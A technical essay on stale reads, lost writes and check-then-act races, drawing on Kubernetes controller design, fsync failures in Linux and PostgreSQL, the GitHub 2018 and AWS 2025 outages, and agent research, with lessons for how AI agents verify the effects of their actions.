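A Kubernetes user describes a desired state, such as three running copies of a web server, and Kubernetes saves the description in a store called etcd. Programs called controllers compare the desired state with the actual one, make changes to bring the actual state closer to the desired one, and repeat this whenever something changes. This is called a reconciliation loop. On each server, or node, a controller called the kubelet starts and stops the Pods assigned to that node.

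An agent that acts, reads back the result and corrects it follows much the same loop as a controller. But a controller repeats the loop indefinitely, so a later pass can often repair a mistake caused by an old read, while an agent usually checks once or twice and then reports. Neither can recover deleted data just by reading again.

Controllers rarely read etcd directly. All requests go through API servers, each of which keeps a copy of the cluster's objects in memory and updates it from a stream of changes. Most controllers keep another copy in their own memory, which an API server updates in the same way. Either copy can lag behind etcd. Each object has a resource version, a number that goes up with every write, and a unique ID, which distinguishes it from any later object with the same name.

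### How a deleted program could start again

In February 2018, Coleman (2018), in *Use of resourceVersion=0 in reflectors for initial sync breaks pod safety*, described how a node could restart a program that Kubernetes had already replaced. The report became issue 59848 in the project's bug tracker. Coleman worked out the following sequence from the design:

1. Kubernetes creates a Pod named pod-0, with ID 1, and assigns it to node 1.
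2. An upgrade deletes pod-0. Node 1 stops the program and removes the Pod's record through the API.
3. Kubernetes creates a new pod-0, with ID 2, on node 2, which starts it.
4. The kubelet on node 1 crashes and restarts. It asks an API server which Pods it should be running.
5. That API server has lost its connection to the rest of the system, and its copy dates from before the deletion. It returns a list that includes pod-0 with ID 1.
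6. Node 1 starts the old pod-0 while the new one is running on node 2.

Some databases and other clustered programs rely on Kubernetes never running two Pods with the same name at once. Another developer asked whether two nodes could end up using the same disk. Coleman thought it possible but had not checked that part of the code.

The kubelet treated an old list as current. The list showed only that pod-0 with ID 1 had been assigned to node 1 at some earlier time. Kubernetes can withdraw an assignment, so it is not a stable property. The deletion of the Pod with ID 1 is stable, and node 1 had carried it out itself. The kubelet could have rejected the list if the crash had not erased its record of that deletion. A read-your-writes guarantee that survived the restart would have prevented the error.

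The kubelet's request set `resourceVersion=0`, which lets an API server answer from its copy, however old it is. Developers had added this to make large clusters faster. Coleman later found that the same thing could happen with only one API server. etcd runs on several machines, and the API server could reconnect to one that had stopped receiving updates at version 10 and so had missed the deletion at version 11 and the replacement Pod at version 12.

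Other controllers used the same setting. In *Kubernetes stale reads, with Madhav Jivrajani* (Kubernetes Podcast from Google, 2024), Jivrajani, an engineer who works on Kubernetes' storage layer, describes a controller that has already increased a program from five Pods to ten. If it then reads an old copy, it may cut the number back to five, and raise it to ten again once it reads a current one. He "cautiously" judges such errors to be rare.

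A conditional write can stop some of these errors, because the API server rejects an update based on an old version of an object. It does not prevent the error in Coleman's example, since starting a program on node 1 doesn't require a write to the API server. It also can't stop an agent from sending an email or running a shell command because of something it read earlier.

### Testing controllers with old and incomplete views

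In *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested how well ten popular controllers, most of which managed databases, coped with such conditions. Their tool, Sieve, first ran an ordinary task, such as shutting down a database and creating it again, and recorded what the controller received and changed. It then repeated the task with a disturbance at a chosen moment and compared the two runs.

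| What the controller saw | How Sieve arranged it | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Its own half-finished work | crashed the controller between two of its writes | 11 |
| An old state | reconnected it to an API server that Sieve had held back | 19 |
| A history with a change missing | withheld updates until a later change had cancelled an earlier one | 7 |

Sieve also exposed nine bugs that its disturbances had not caused, for a total of 46. By publication, the controllers' developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 22. Only eight of the 227 failed tests were false alarms.

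In one test, a user shut down a MongoDB database and then created a new one with the same name. Sieve connected the controller to an API server that still showed the first database marked for deletion. The controller deleted all the Pods and storage volumes under that name, which now belonged to the new database. Checking the unique ID as well as the name would have prevented this.

A controller for RabbitMQ, a messaging system, drew a wrong conclusion from an up-to-date read. To enlarge a disk from 10 to 15 gigabytes, the controller wrote the new size in one field and then in a second, which triggered Kubernetes to do the resizing. Sieve crashed the controller between the two writes. After restarting, it read "15" in the first field, concluded that the resizing was done and never resized the disk. The "15" came from the controller's own earlier write, so it wasn't evidence that the resizing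 had happened. An agent can make the same mistake if it marks a ticket "resolved" before doing the repair and later reads the ticket to check whether the repair was done.

A controller for Cassandra was supposed to delete a storage volume when Kubernetes marked the matching Pod for deletion. Sieve hid that mark from the controller until the Pod was gone, so the volume stayed in place indefinitely, even though the controller's current view showed a volume without a Pod.

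Checking only the final state would have missed many of the bugs. Comparing the final states of the two runs revealed 28 of them, and comparing how often each object had been created or deleted revealed 17 more. One controller, for example, deleted the proxy that directed users to a database and later recreated it. The final state looked normal, but users had temporarily lost access to the database. Error messages and crashes revealed only five bugs, four of which the comparisons also found.

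The bug counts don't show how often controllers fail in practice, because Sieve deliberately created the conditions most likely to cause trouble. One bug required a crash within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds in a test lasting 440 seconds. The results also describe controllers as they were in 2022 or earlier, and Kubernetes has since changed how controllers get their data.

### The cost of always reading etcd

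A restarted node would get the current state if it read its list of Pods from etcd. But etcd can't select the Pods that belong to one node, so an API server has to fetch all the Pods from etcd and filter them itself (Kubernetes, 2024).

The Kubernetes design document *KEP-2340* gives the example of a cluster with 5,000 nodes and 30 Pods on each. A node needs a list of its 30 Pods, but the API server has to fetch 150,000 to produce it. If every node restarts after an outage, the API servers have to process 750 million Pod records.

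Coleman feared that this would reduce the largest workable cluster from 5,000 nodes to about 1,000. Wojciech Tyczynski, another Kubernetes developer, replied that nodes shouldn't normally all restart at once. Coleman still thought it might bring down an API server during cluster startup.

Tyczynski suggested using the resource version as a version token. A component that has already seen version N could ask for a list at least as recent as N, and the API server would wait until its copy reached that version. Since Kubernetes 1.18, components have used this approach when they need a new list while running, so they can no longer go back to an older state than they have already seen.

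However, a restarted component no longer knows N. It would have to get the current version from etcd, and in 2018 Coleman concluded that it could only do so by writing something. In 2019 Coleman still called the restart problem the most severe known threat to Kubernetes' safety guarantees.

### Consistent reads from the cache

KEP-2340 solves the problem by checking how recent the API server's copy is and then reading from that copy. Suppose the restarted node asks for its Pods when etcd is at version 120:

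1. The API server asks etcd for the current version, using a request that returns no objects. The answer is 120.
2. The API server's copy has only reached version 117, so the request waits.
3. Every 100 milliseconds, the API server asks etcd how far the stream of Pod changes has progressed.
4. etcd confirms that it has sent every Pod change up to version 120.
5. The API server selects the node's 30 Pods from its copy and returns them.

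Every write that finished before the node's request has a version of 120 or lower, so the list must reflect it. One of those writes deleted the old pod-0, so node 1 would not start that Pod again.

The API server has to request progress updates from etcd because it receives a separate stream for each kind of object. If versions 118 to 120 were all changes to other kinds, the Pod stream would carry none of them, and the API server could not determine whether its copy was complete or behind. It may need to send more than one request, because etcd's first response may give a version below 120 if etcd is still processing a burst of changes.

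The method depends on etcd reporting its progress correctly. Older releases had a bug that sometimes made etcd report reaching a version before it had sent the change with that number. The API server would then return an incomplete list as if it were current. KEP-2340 describes this as a "silent corruption" that nobody can detect automatically before acting on the data. The etcd developers fixed the bug in versions 3.4.25 and 3.5.8, and API servers now check etcd's version when they start.

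Kubernetes turned on consistent reads from the cache by default in version 1.31, in August 2024. Almost a year later, API servers were using them for more than 80% of the list requests they answered. The cache was recent enough within 110 milliseconds in 99.9% of cases, and within the three-second time limit in 99.999%. In the developers' tests, listing from the cache was 20 to 50 times faster than listing from etcd. KEP-2340 now declares the feature ready for promotion from beta to stable. According to Kubernetes (2025), API servers in version 1.34 answer nearly all read requests from memory.

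Solving the restart problem also required components to stop requesting lists that could be of any age. Kubernetes' *KEP-3157* (2022) provides a way to do this. A starting component opens a stream, and the API server sends every existing object, then a marker that the initial list is complete, and then later changes. The API server ensures that the initial list is at least as recent as the request. Kubernetes' *How the controller-runtime Cache Actually Works*, revised in August 2026, says that current versions use this stream by default and fall back to an ordinary list.

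An API server that has lost contact with etcd can't confirm the current version, so the restarted node has to wait or try another API server. Programs the node should be running may start late, but an old list won't cause it to start one that has been deleted.

### Waiting for a controller's own writes

After its first list, a controller normally reads from its own copy of the cluster's state, which can fall behind. In an example from Kubernetes, a controller changes the number of Pods from three to five, gets a success reply, immediately reads the number back and gets three. The write went straight to the API server, but the read came from the controller's memory, which the change had not yet reached. The delay is usually a few milliseconds, but it has no guaranteed limit.

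A controller can take the wrong action if its copy of the cluster's state is out of date. Suppose it should keep three Pods running and its copy shows two. It creates a third, but if it reads the copy again before the copy is updated, the count is still two and it creates a fourth.

Kubernetes' *KEP-5647* (2025) addresses this by having the controller record the version of its last write. The controller does nothing more to the object it is managing until its copy of the cluster's state has reached that version. Version 1.36, released in April 2026, turned this on by default for four built-in controllers, chosen because they manage Pods, which are usually the objects that programs change most heavily.

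Two functions do most of the work. `WroteAt` records the version of a write, and `EnsureReady` checks whether the copy has caught up. For a group of three Pods called "web", with the functions' arguments simplified, the sequence might be:

```
copy at version 500     shows 2 Pods
controller              creates a Pod → success, version 507
                        WroteAt(web, Pods, 507)

copy at version 503     still shows 2 Pods
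                        EnsureReady(web) → false; controller waits

copy at version 509     shows 3 Pods
                        EnsureReady(web) → true; controller continues
```

At version 503 the controller puts "web" back in its queue and tries again later, waiting longer after each failed check. It can keep working on other groups in the meantime, because the wait applies only to "web".

Comparing versions is more reliable than looking for the new Pod. If somebody deletes the Pod at version 508, a controller that waits for it to appear may wait forever. With the version check, the controller can establish that its copy at version 509 already includes the creation. If the Pod is missing from that copy, it has since been removed, and the controller can correctly create a replacement.

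The version number must match what the copy contains. If a controller's copy had version number 509 before it had all the changes up to 509, `EnsureReady` could return true too early. Kubernetes 1.36 therefore also lets the copy add a batch of changes, such as an initial list, as a single unit.

Waiting is also risky, because a bug that keeps `EnsureReady` false may cause the controller to stop managing an object altogether. Version 1.36 counts how often each of the four controllers skips work because it is waiting for data, so an operator can see when this happens.

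The version comes with the success reply, as in the design of Terry and colleagues. If that reply is lost, `EnsureReady` can therefore return true before the copy shows the write.

### Changes made by others

When `EnsureReady` returns true at version 509, the controller's copy includes its own recorded writes. It also includes everyone else's changes to Pods up to version 509, because all writes share one sequence of numbers. The result gives no information about later versions. If a user deletes a Pod at version 511, the controller may still act as if that Pod existed.

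Red Hat's *Static pod node controller can overwrite nodestatuses with stale information* describes a bug of this kind in OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. One controller read the status of several nodes from its own copy and wrote all the fields back. If another controller had updated a status and the update had not yet reached that copy, the first controller could replace it with the old value. Waiting for its own last write to appear in its copy would not have prevented this, because the missing update came from another controller.

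A conditional write protects against this. If the first controller includes the resource version it read, the API server returns a "409 Conflict" error when that version is no longer current. The controller can then read again and decide whether its change still makes sense. However, the condition covers only the object being changed. A controller that creates a Pod because "web" should have three isn't protected if a user has just lowered that number to two, since the number is stored in a different object.

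For more disruptive actions, KEP-5647 proposes that a controller first read the node's lease, a record the node regularly renews to show that it is working, directly from the API server. If the controller's copy of the lease is old, a node that is running normally may look dead. If the direct read was newer than the copy, the controller would pause until the copy had caught up. The proposal lists this protection as a requirement for the feature's final release.

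The Kubernetes project warns that even a direct read doesn't fix a true race between two writers, because another write may be in progress during the read.

### After a restart

A controller keeps its `WroteAt` records only in memory. After a restart, it has no record of writing version 507, so it has no basis for rejecting a copy from version 503. KEP-5647 says that controllers will probably need a solution to issue 59848 before they can fully rely on their copies after a restart.

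The streamed first list fills much of this gap. It is at least as recent as the new request, so it reflects every write that finished before the restart, even though the controller no longer has a record of them. An agent whose harness has restarted can likewise start with one strongly consistent read, if the system offers one.

The harness could also save the last version token to disk. It should handle the token itself, because the language model may copy it wrongly. KEP-2340 rejects a similar approach for Kubernetes out of concern that developers tracking versions in their own programs would introduce errors that are hard to find.

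Neither method covers a write that was still in transit when the controller stopped. After restarting, the controller may get a current list that lacks the Pod it requested, and request another just before the first request goes through. It can avoid creating a duplicate by giving the Pod a fixed name, such as pod-0, because the API server rejects a second Pod with the same name. The name works like an idempotency key as long as the first Pod exists.

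## Data that can be read back and is later lost

When a Kubernetes controller's copy has reached version 507, the controller can conclude that its write is visible (reads return it), but not that it is durable (it will survive a failure such as a power cut). The system can still lose a value after an agent has read it back correctly and without lag.

### New data that is only in memory

When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally puts the new data in memory, reports success and copies the data to disk later. This makes writing faster, because disks are much slower than memory and the system can save many changes together. The part of memory used for this is the page cache. A page in it is "dirty" if it has changes that still need saving, and "clean" otherwise. As Rebello, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, explain, reads also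 come from the page cache if the data is there. The following history is therefore possible:

```
agent    writes config.txt → success
agent    reads config.txt → new text          (from memory)
         the power fails and the machine restarts
agent    reads config.txt → old text          (from disk)
```

A second agent on the same machine would also have read the new text before the power cut, because programs on a machine share the page cache.

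To keep data from being lost, a program can call `fsync`, which sends a file's dirty pages to the disk and waits for the disk to save them. An agent that doesn't know whether its file-editing tool calls `fsync` can conclude from a read-back only that the file has the new text now.

Calling `fsync` in a later tool call may not protect an earlier write from being lost. despairlabs' *fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op* (2025) argues that a successful call guarantees only the writes made through the same file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file. A tool call that reopens the file gets a new descriptor. In 2018, however, Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, read the POSIX standard as covering all earlier writes to the file. The tool that writes the file can avoid depending on either reading by calling `fsync` before it closes the file.

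### When fsync fails

`fsync` can fail because the disk can't save a block. Rebello and colleagues tested what three Linux file systems do after such a failure. They ran small programs that changed or extended a file, made one block write fail in each run, and compared the page cache with the disk.

All three file systems marked the page clean, although the disk didn't have the new data, and none of them retried the write. If a program repeated `fsync` after the error, the second call could succeed without saving anything, because there were no dirty pages left to save.

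| File system | Which `fsync` reports the error | What a read then returns |
|---|---|---|
| ext4, default mode | the current one | new data while the page stays in memory, then old data |
| ext4, data-journaling mode | the next one | new data while the page stays in memory, then old data |
| XFS | the current one | new data while the page stays in memory, then old data |
| Btrfs | the current one | old data |

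After a failed `fsync`, an agent that reads the file back on Btrfs sees that its change is missing, but on ext4 and XFS it sees the new text and may dismiss the error as harmless. The old text returns when the operating system reuses the memory holding the new text, or when the machine restarts.

The error comes late in ext4's data-journaling mode because the file system writes new data to a recovery journal before copying it to its final location. The first `fsync` succeeds once the data is in the journal. If the later copy fails, the next `fsync` reports the error, but the agent may have finished its task by then.

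The system log is a better place than the file to look for failed writes. Rebello and colleagues found that all three file systems they tested logged every failed block write.

Linux gives up on unsaved data partly because keeping it can waste memory. If somebody pulls out a USB stick, for example, the pages meant for it can never be saved. In *Postgres, fsync, and OSs (specifically linux)*, a discussion among PostgreSQL developers, one participant points out that keeping all unsaved pages for a retry could turn a disk error into a memory shortage. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors*, FreeBSD does keep such pages marked as unsaved, so a later `fsync` tries to save them again.

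According to the wiki, `fsync` could miss errors before Linux 4.13. Since version 4.16, it reports an error even if the program has closed and reopened the file, with rare exceptions. But it reports the error only once, and Linux still discards the unsaved data, so repeating `fsync` remains unsafe.

After a failed `fsync`, an agent should write the data again, preferably to another disk, and then call `fsync` on the new copy. It should do this before restarting anything, because the page cache may contain the only good copy.

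### How PostgreSQL lost confirmed data

The PostgreSQL database records each change in a log and calls `fsync` on the log before it confirms the change to the user. It later updates the files that contain the tables. It periodically runs a checkpoint, which calls `fsync` on these files so that PostgreSQL no longer needs the older part of the log.

In March 2018, Ringer (2018), in *PostgreSQL's handling of fsync() errors is unsafe and risks data loss*, described how this had gone wrong for one user:

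1. PostgreSQL wrote changes to a table file, and they went into the page cache.
2. The operating system tried to save them, but the storage failed.
3. A checkpoint called `fsync`, which reported the error. PostgreSQL abandoned the checkpoint and kept the log.
4. PostgreSQL tried the checkpoint again. This time `fsync` succeeded, because the operating system had cleared the error after reporting it.
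5. PostgreSQL completed the checkpoint and stopped relying on log entries that were now the only durable copy.

On Linux, a successful `fsync` covered only the writes since the previous call, even if that call had failed. PostgreSQL's developers had assumed that it covered every write since the last successful call. Rebello and colleagues note that PostgreSQL had used `fsync` incorrectly for 20 years. In this case, Ringer's team could still recover the data by forcing PostgreSQL to replay the log from before the false checkpoint.

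Ringer proposed that PostgreSQL should deliberately crash when `fsync` fails. A crash makes PostgreSQL rebuild its tables from the log, which repeats the lost writes as well as the `fsync`. The developers adopted the proposal in November 2018 and applied it to all supported versions (Munro, 2018, *PANIC on fsync() failure*). MySQL and MongoDB made similar changes.

PostgreSQL (2026) released version 19, the current one, on November 19, 2026. The database still crashes by default if it can't save its table files, according to PostgreSQL's *Error Handling*. Administrators can turn this off with the `data_sync_retry` setting, but the manual advises them to find out first how their operating system treats unsaved data.

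### Five databases after a failed fsync

Rebello and colleagues also tested five data-storage programs, each set up to be as durable as possible. They built a file system, CuttleFS, that could imitate how ext4, XFS and Btrfs react to a failed write. In each test, a program saved one record while CuttleFS made part of the write fail. They then read all the records back, with and without restarting the program, and with and without clearing the page from the cache.

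| Program | Response to the failed `fsync` | Examples of later reads |
|---|---|---|
| Redis 5.0.7 | ignored it and reported success | old, corrupt or missing data after a restart |
| LMDB 0.9.24 | reported failure | the new value after a machine restart |
| LevelDB 1.22 | reported failure | the new value after a program restart |
| SQLite 3.30.1 | reported failure | the new value or a corrupt one |
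| PostgreSQL 12.0 | crashed and recovered from its log | the new value after recovery, although the write had apparently failed |

An agent using this version of Redis could have received a success reply, read its data back correctly any number of times, and still lost it. Redis answers reads from memory and uses the file only to rebuild that memory after a restart, so none of those reads would have checked what was on disk.

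The other four programs could make the opposite error, in which a write that appeared to fail took effect. When PostgreSQL restarted, the failed log entry was still in the page cache, so PostgreSQL read it and applied the change. If the whole machine had restarted, PostgreSQL would have read the log from the disk and rejected the entry. An agent that loses its connection in such a crash should treat the result as unknown.

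These tests used a single record and versions from around 2020, so they don't show how often such errors happen or how current versions of all five programs behave. Some of the errors also required an unusual fault. For LMDB, the disk had to save the small part of a page that mattered but fail to save another part of the same page.

### Writes undone by a change of leader

Replicated databases can lose visible data even if every disk works. In many of them, one server, the primary, accepts all the writes and sends them to the other replicas. If the primary fails, another replica takes over, which is called a failover. With asynchronous replication, the primary confirms a write without waiting for any other replica to receive it:

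```
agent    writes status = active on server A → success
agent    reads status from A → active
         A fails; B takes over without having received the write
agent    reads status from B → inactive
```

After an ordinary stale read, the agent can wait for the replica to catch up. Waiting doesn't help here, because B is now the authority and A must discard the write before it can follow B.

Finding the value on another replica doesn't rule out losing it later. Suppose the write has reached replicas A and C but not B. The agent can read "active" from both A and C, but the database will still lose the write if B takes over as primary.

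PostgreSQL's *Synchronous Replication* explains that the amount of data lost in a failover is proportional to the replication delay at that moment. If a database accepts 200 writes a second and its replica is five seconds behind, a failover would lose about 1,000 writes. The risk to any one write is usually small. If a database fails over once a year and loses the last five seconds of writes each time, a write made at a random moment has about a 1 in 6 million chance of being lost. An agent repairing a fault faces a higher risk because it is working when a failover is most likely.

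If the agent later finds the old status, it can't conclude that somebody changed it back, even if the write returned success and an earlier read showed "active". A failover may have removed the write, and the record itself would look the same either way.

### GitHub's 43-second network break

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes such a case. GitHub, which hosts software projects, stored data such as issues and pull requests in clusters of MySQL databases. Each cluster had a primary and up to dozens of replicas, and a program called Orchestrator managed failovers.

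At 22:52 UTC on October 21, 2018, maintenance work cut the link between GitHub's main East Coast data centre and its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. Orchestrator's nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a majority and made West Coast servers the new primaries. When the link returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the West Coast.

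The East Coast databases had accepted several seconds of writes that had never reached the West Coast. One of the busiest clusters had 954 such writes. Orchestrator required a majority of its own nodes to agree on which servers should become primaries, but this didn't ensure that those servers had all the confirmed writes.

GitHub couldn't simply switch back, because each coast's databases now had writes that the other's lacked. By the time engineers were weighing their options, the West Coast databases had more than 30 minutes of new data. The engineers kept the West Coast data as the authoritative copy and rebuilt the East Coast databases, partly from backups of several terabytes.

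| Time (UTC) | State of the recovery |
|---|---|
| October 21, 22:52 | West Coast servers take over |
| October 22, 11:12 | all primaries are back on the East Coast, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
| October 22, 16:24 | the replicas have caught up |
| October 22, 23:03 | GitHub has processed the backlog of delayed jobs |
| October 30 | GitHub is still reconciling the stranded writes |

Between 11:12 and 16:24, GitHub's users also faced ordinary stale reads, because each request had a good chance of reaching a replica that was hours out of date. A user or program whose change was missing could not have told from the page whether the change was delayed or stranded.

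GitHub reported that it lost no user data, because it had saved the database logs containing the stranded writes. Engineers still had to work out which writes they could apply automatically and which they needed to discuss with users. Some users had already repeated their writes, so applying the originals might have created duplicates. Such cases are easier to resolve if an agent gives a repeated write the same random identifier as the original.

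GitHub's main technical fix was to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions. This avoids the slow cross-country connections that prolonged the incident, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a new primary within the same region has every confirmed write.

### Evidence that a write will survive

Because a read-back tests visibility, an agent needs other evidence for durability. PostgreSQL 19 lets clients check each property separately. Every change has a position in the log, which works as a version token, and a client can use the new command `WAIT FOR` to wait until a server has processed the log up to that position. PostgreSQL's *WAIT FOR* describes four modes, three of which apply to a standby, a replica that can take over from the primary:

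| Mode | What success shows |
|---|---|
| `standby_replay` | the standby has applied the change, so reads there can return it |
| `standby_write` | the standby has passed the change to its operating system |
| `standby_flush` | the standby has saved the change to disk |
| `primary_flush` | the primary has saved the change to disk |

On the primary, a change can be readable before it is durable. Under the asynchronous commit setting, PostgreSQL makes a change visible and reports success before the log reaches the disk, according to a copy of its documentation kept by begriffs. A standby can save a change before applying it, so the change may be durable there before any read returns it.

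`WAIT FOR` compares only positions in the log, so it can mislead an agent after a failover. Suppose an agent's write is at position 500 on server A. Server B has received the log only up to 480 when it takes over, and it adds different changes from there. Once a standby that follows B reaches position 510, `WAIT FOR` returns success there for position 500, although the standby has never received the agent's write. PostgreSQL gives each such branch of history a timeline number, which applications should check themselves, according to the manual.

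A successful flush is good evidence that a write will survive a crash or power cut, but not the loss of the disk. In rare cases, a flush falsely reports success. The OpenZFS file system is designed to wait until the data is on disk instead of returning an error, but despairlabs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can’t fail (and what happens when it does)* (2024) describes how it could report success after a storage failure without saving the data.

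A later fault can also undo a correct flush. Rebello (2021), a longer version of the 2020 study, describes a program that created a file on ext4 and successfully called `fsync` on the file and its folder. ext4 had saved the change in its journal but then failed to copy the folder's list of names to its final place on disk. When the program created a second file, ext4 loaded the old list from disk and the first file disappeared from the folder. A forced disk check could recover the contents, but not necessarily under the original name.

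Reading the data after a restart tests more than an ordinary read-back if the restart clears the page cache. Restarting only the database is not enough, because PostgreSQL, for example, can recover from a log entry that is still in the cache. Restarting the machine clears the cache, but it interrupts everyone else using the machine and may destroy the last good copy of unsaved data. A successful read afterwards shows that the data survived this restart, but the data can still be lost if the disk later breaks or a replica without the write takes over.

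For replicated data, confirmation by a majority of replicas is usually the strongest evidence that a write will survive. If a majority must also approve any new leader, at least one of the approving replicas has the write, because any two majorities overlap. The failover procedure must then ensure that the new leader has the write, either by choosing a replica that has it or by copying it to the new leader before it takes over.

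Whether a confirmed change can be lost also depends on what the confirmation requires. PostgreSQL can make a commit wait for chosen standbys, and its `synchronous_commit` setting determines what they must do before they reply. According to the documentation quoted in *Request for further clarification on synchronous_commit*, with `remote_write` a standby replies once it has passed the change to its operating system. The change then survives a crash of the standby's database program, but not necessarily a crash of its operating system. If each standby must flush the change to disk before replying, the change is lost only if the storage of the primary and all those standbys becomes corrupt.

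An agent can't learn any of this by reading the record it changed. It has to look at the database's settings or ask for a stronger confirmation when it writes. If it can do neither, it could report, "The database confirmed the change and a read returned it. I have not confirmed that any other replica has saved it."

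## The AWS outage of October 2025 and checks that expire before the action

Even if an agent's read is current and the data is safe on disk, the value may change before the agent acts on it. Conventional software has the same problem. In October 2025, a program at AWS acted on the result of a check that was out of date, which led to an outage affecting thousands of companies.

### How an old plan replaced a newer one

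Clients find AWS's DynamoDB database by looking up its name in DNS, which returns the addresses of load balancers. AWS has to update these DNS records often, because it adds load balancers and hardware fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that did this in the Northern Virginia Region:

- The DNS Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan for each endpoint, a name that clients connect to. The plan listed which load balancers the endpoint should use and how much traffic each should get.
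- Three DNS Enactors, running independently in different locations, picked up the latest plan and applied it to one endpoint after another.

If one Enactor failed, the others could continue, but two could also apply different plans at once. Before starting a plan, an Enactor therefore checked that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It made this check only once, not for each endpoint.

On the night of October 19, one Enactor had to retry several endpoints and fell far behind. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was:

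```
Enactor 1   is plan 100 newer than the last one applied? → yes
            (long delay; the Planner produces many newer plans)
Enactor 2   applies plan 150 to every endpoint
Enactor 1   applies plan 100 to DynamoDB's main endpoint
Enactor 2   deletes plans much older than 150, including plan 100
            the main endpoint has no addresses left
```

Enactor 1's check was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by the time the Enactor reached the main endpoint. Each update ran as a transaction, which ensured that an endpoint got one complete plan rather than a mixture of two, but evidently did not require the new plan to be newer than the one it replaced.

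The clean-up deleted plans based on their age, but deleting an old plan is safe only if no endpoint is using it. Deleting the active plan also stopped every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

A read-back would not have prevented the overwrite. If Enactor 1 had read the record after its update, it would have found plan 100, as intended, because the write had succeeded even though it should never have happened.

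The main endpoint lost its addresses at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25. Clients could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their stored DNS answers expired. EC2, which depends on DynamoDB, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. The outage tracker DownDetector received over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

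AWS's summary does not explain why Enactor 1 was so slow, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* pointed out. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later gave a talk about the failure. A third-party write-up of the talk, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, mentions unusual delays in acquiring locks and a race between three Enactors, whereas AWS's summary describes two.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on. A conditional write, such as "replace the current plan only if this one is newer", would have stopped the overwrite. The DNS service would have compared the two plans at the moment of replacement and rejected plan 100 however late it arrived.

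### Why a language model widens the gap

Security researchers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a classic case in which a program checks that a user may open the file at a certain path and then opens that path. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one. The program can avoid this by opening the file first and then checking the open file, because later changes to the path don't affect which file it has open.

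In ordinary software, the gap between a check and the action may last a fraction of a millisecond. For an agent, the gap also includes the model's thinking time, which Jiang and colleagues put at 5 to 15 seconds per reasoning step for an agent that operates a web browser. If the agent needs a person's approval, the gap may last for hours.

Old readings also stay in the model's context, the text it works from. Lyu and colleagues, who built the CoAgent system, explain that harnesses normally add new results to the end of the context and leave the rest unchanged so the model can reuse its earlier processing of that text. If an agent reads a limit of 100 and somebody then lowers it to 50, the model may still use 100 many steps later.

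Locking everything an agent has read would keep those readings valid, but other agents would have to wait while the first agent's model runs. Lyu and colleagues tested locking on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, with ten trials of each pair. Without coordination, the two agents produced an acceptable result in only 13% of trials. Locking greatly improved the results, but the agents often blocked each other, and running them together was only 4% faster than running them one after the other.

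CoAgent instead adds a notice to an agent's context when another agent changes something it has read, and the model decides whether the change matters. Five of the 100 trials failed because the model misjudged a notice. In the Kubernetes example, one agent had copied a faulty service. After the other agent repaired the original, a notice led the first agent to correct its copy with a single change 6.4 seconds later. However, CoAgent can only send notices about changes made through its own tools, so if a person changes the record directly, the old value stays in the agent's context without warning.

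### Shortening the gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this fault in language-model agents, according to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office jobs, and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if an agent had to read something and later act as if it had not changed, such as finding a free time in a calendar and then booking it. They found 56 of the 66 vulnerable. The label means that a badly timed change could cause an error, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

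With GPT-4o as the main model, they tried three remedies:

- Rewriting the user's request to encourage fresh checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two tools into one let the harness run both without returning to the model in between. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

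Using all three together reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined tools as atomic (indivisible), but another program can still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds. Combining tools also works only if ordinary code can make the decision between the two steps.

Jiang and colleagues also moved the check closer to the action. Their software watched a web page while the model was thinking and looked for changes just before the agent clicked. This reduced the gap between check and click from around 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. Warning the model in its prompt that pages can change made no measurable difference, because it didn't alter the order of events.

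A simple formula gives an idea of what these reductions are worth. If changes to a record come at random, with an average time T between them, then for a gap of length t:

```
chance of at least one change in the gap = 1 − e^(−t / T)
```

For a record that changes once a minute on average, this gives:

| Gap | Length | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Two tools combined into one | 0.07 s | 0.1% |
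| Check just before a browser click | 0.13 s | 0.2% |
| Two separate tool calls | 1.70 s | 2.8% |
| One step of a browser agent | 10 s | 15% |
| Wait for a person's approval | 5 min | 99% |

The formula assumes that changes are unrelated to the agent's work. This may not hold, because an attacker may time a change to fall between the check and the action, and during an outage several people and programs may be changing the same settings as the agent.

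### Putting the check inside the write

A conditional write leaves no gap for anything its condition covers. Suppose an agent has read that a data snapshot called "sales" passed validation and is at version 17, and now wants to promote it for general use. In simplified database commands, it could attach either of these conditions:

```
version guard
    UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
    WHERE name = 'sales' AND version = 17

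condition guard
    UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
    WHERE name = 'sales' AND validation = 'PASSED'
      AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK'
      AND promoted = false
```

The database returns the number of records it changed. A result of "1" shows that the condition was true at the moment of the write, which neither an earlier check nor a read-back can show. A result of "0" means no record met the condition.

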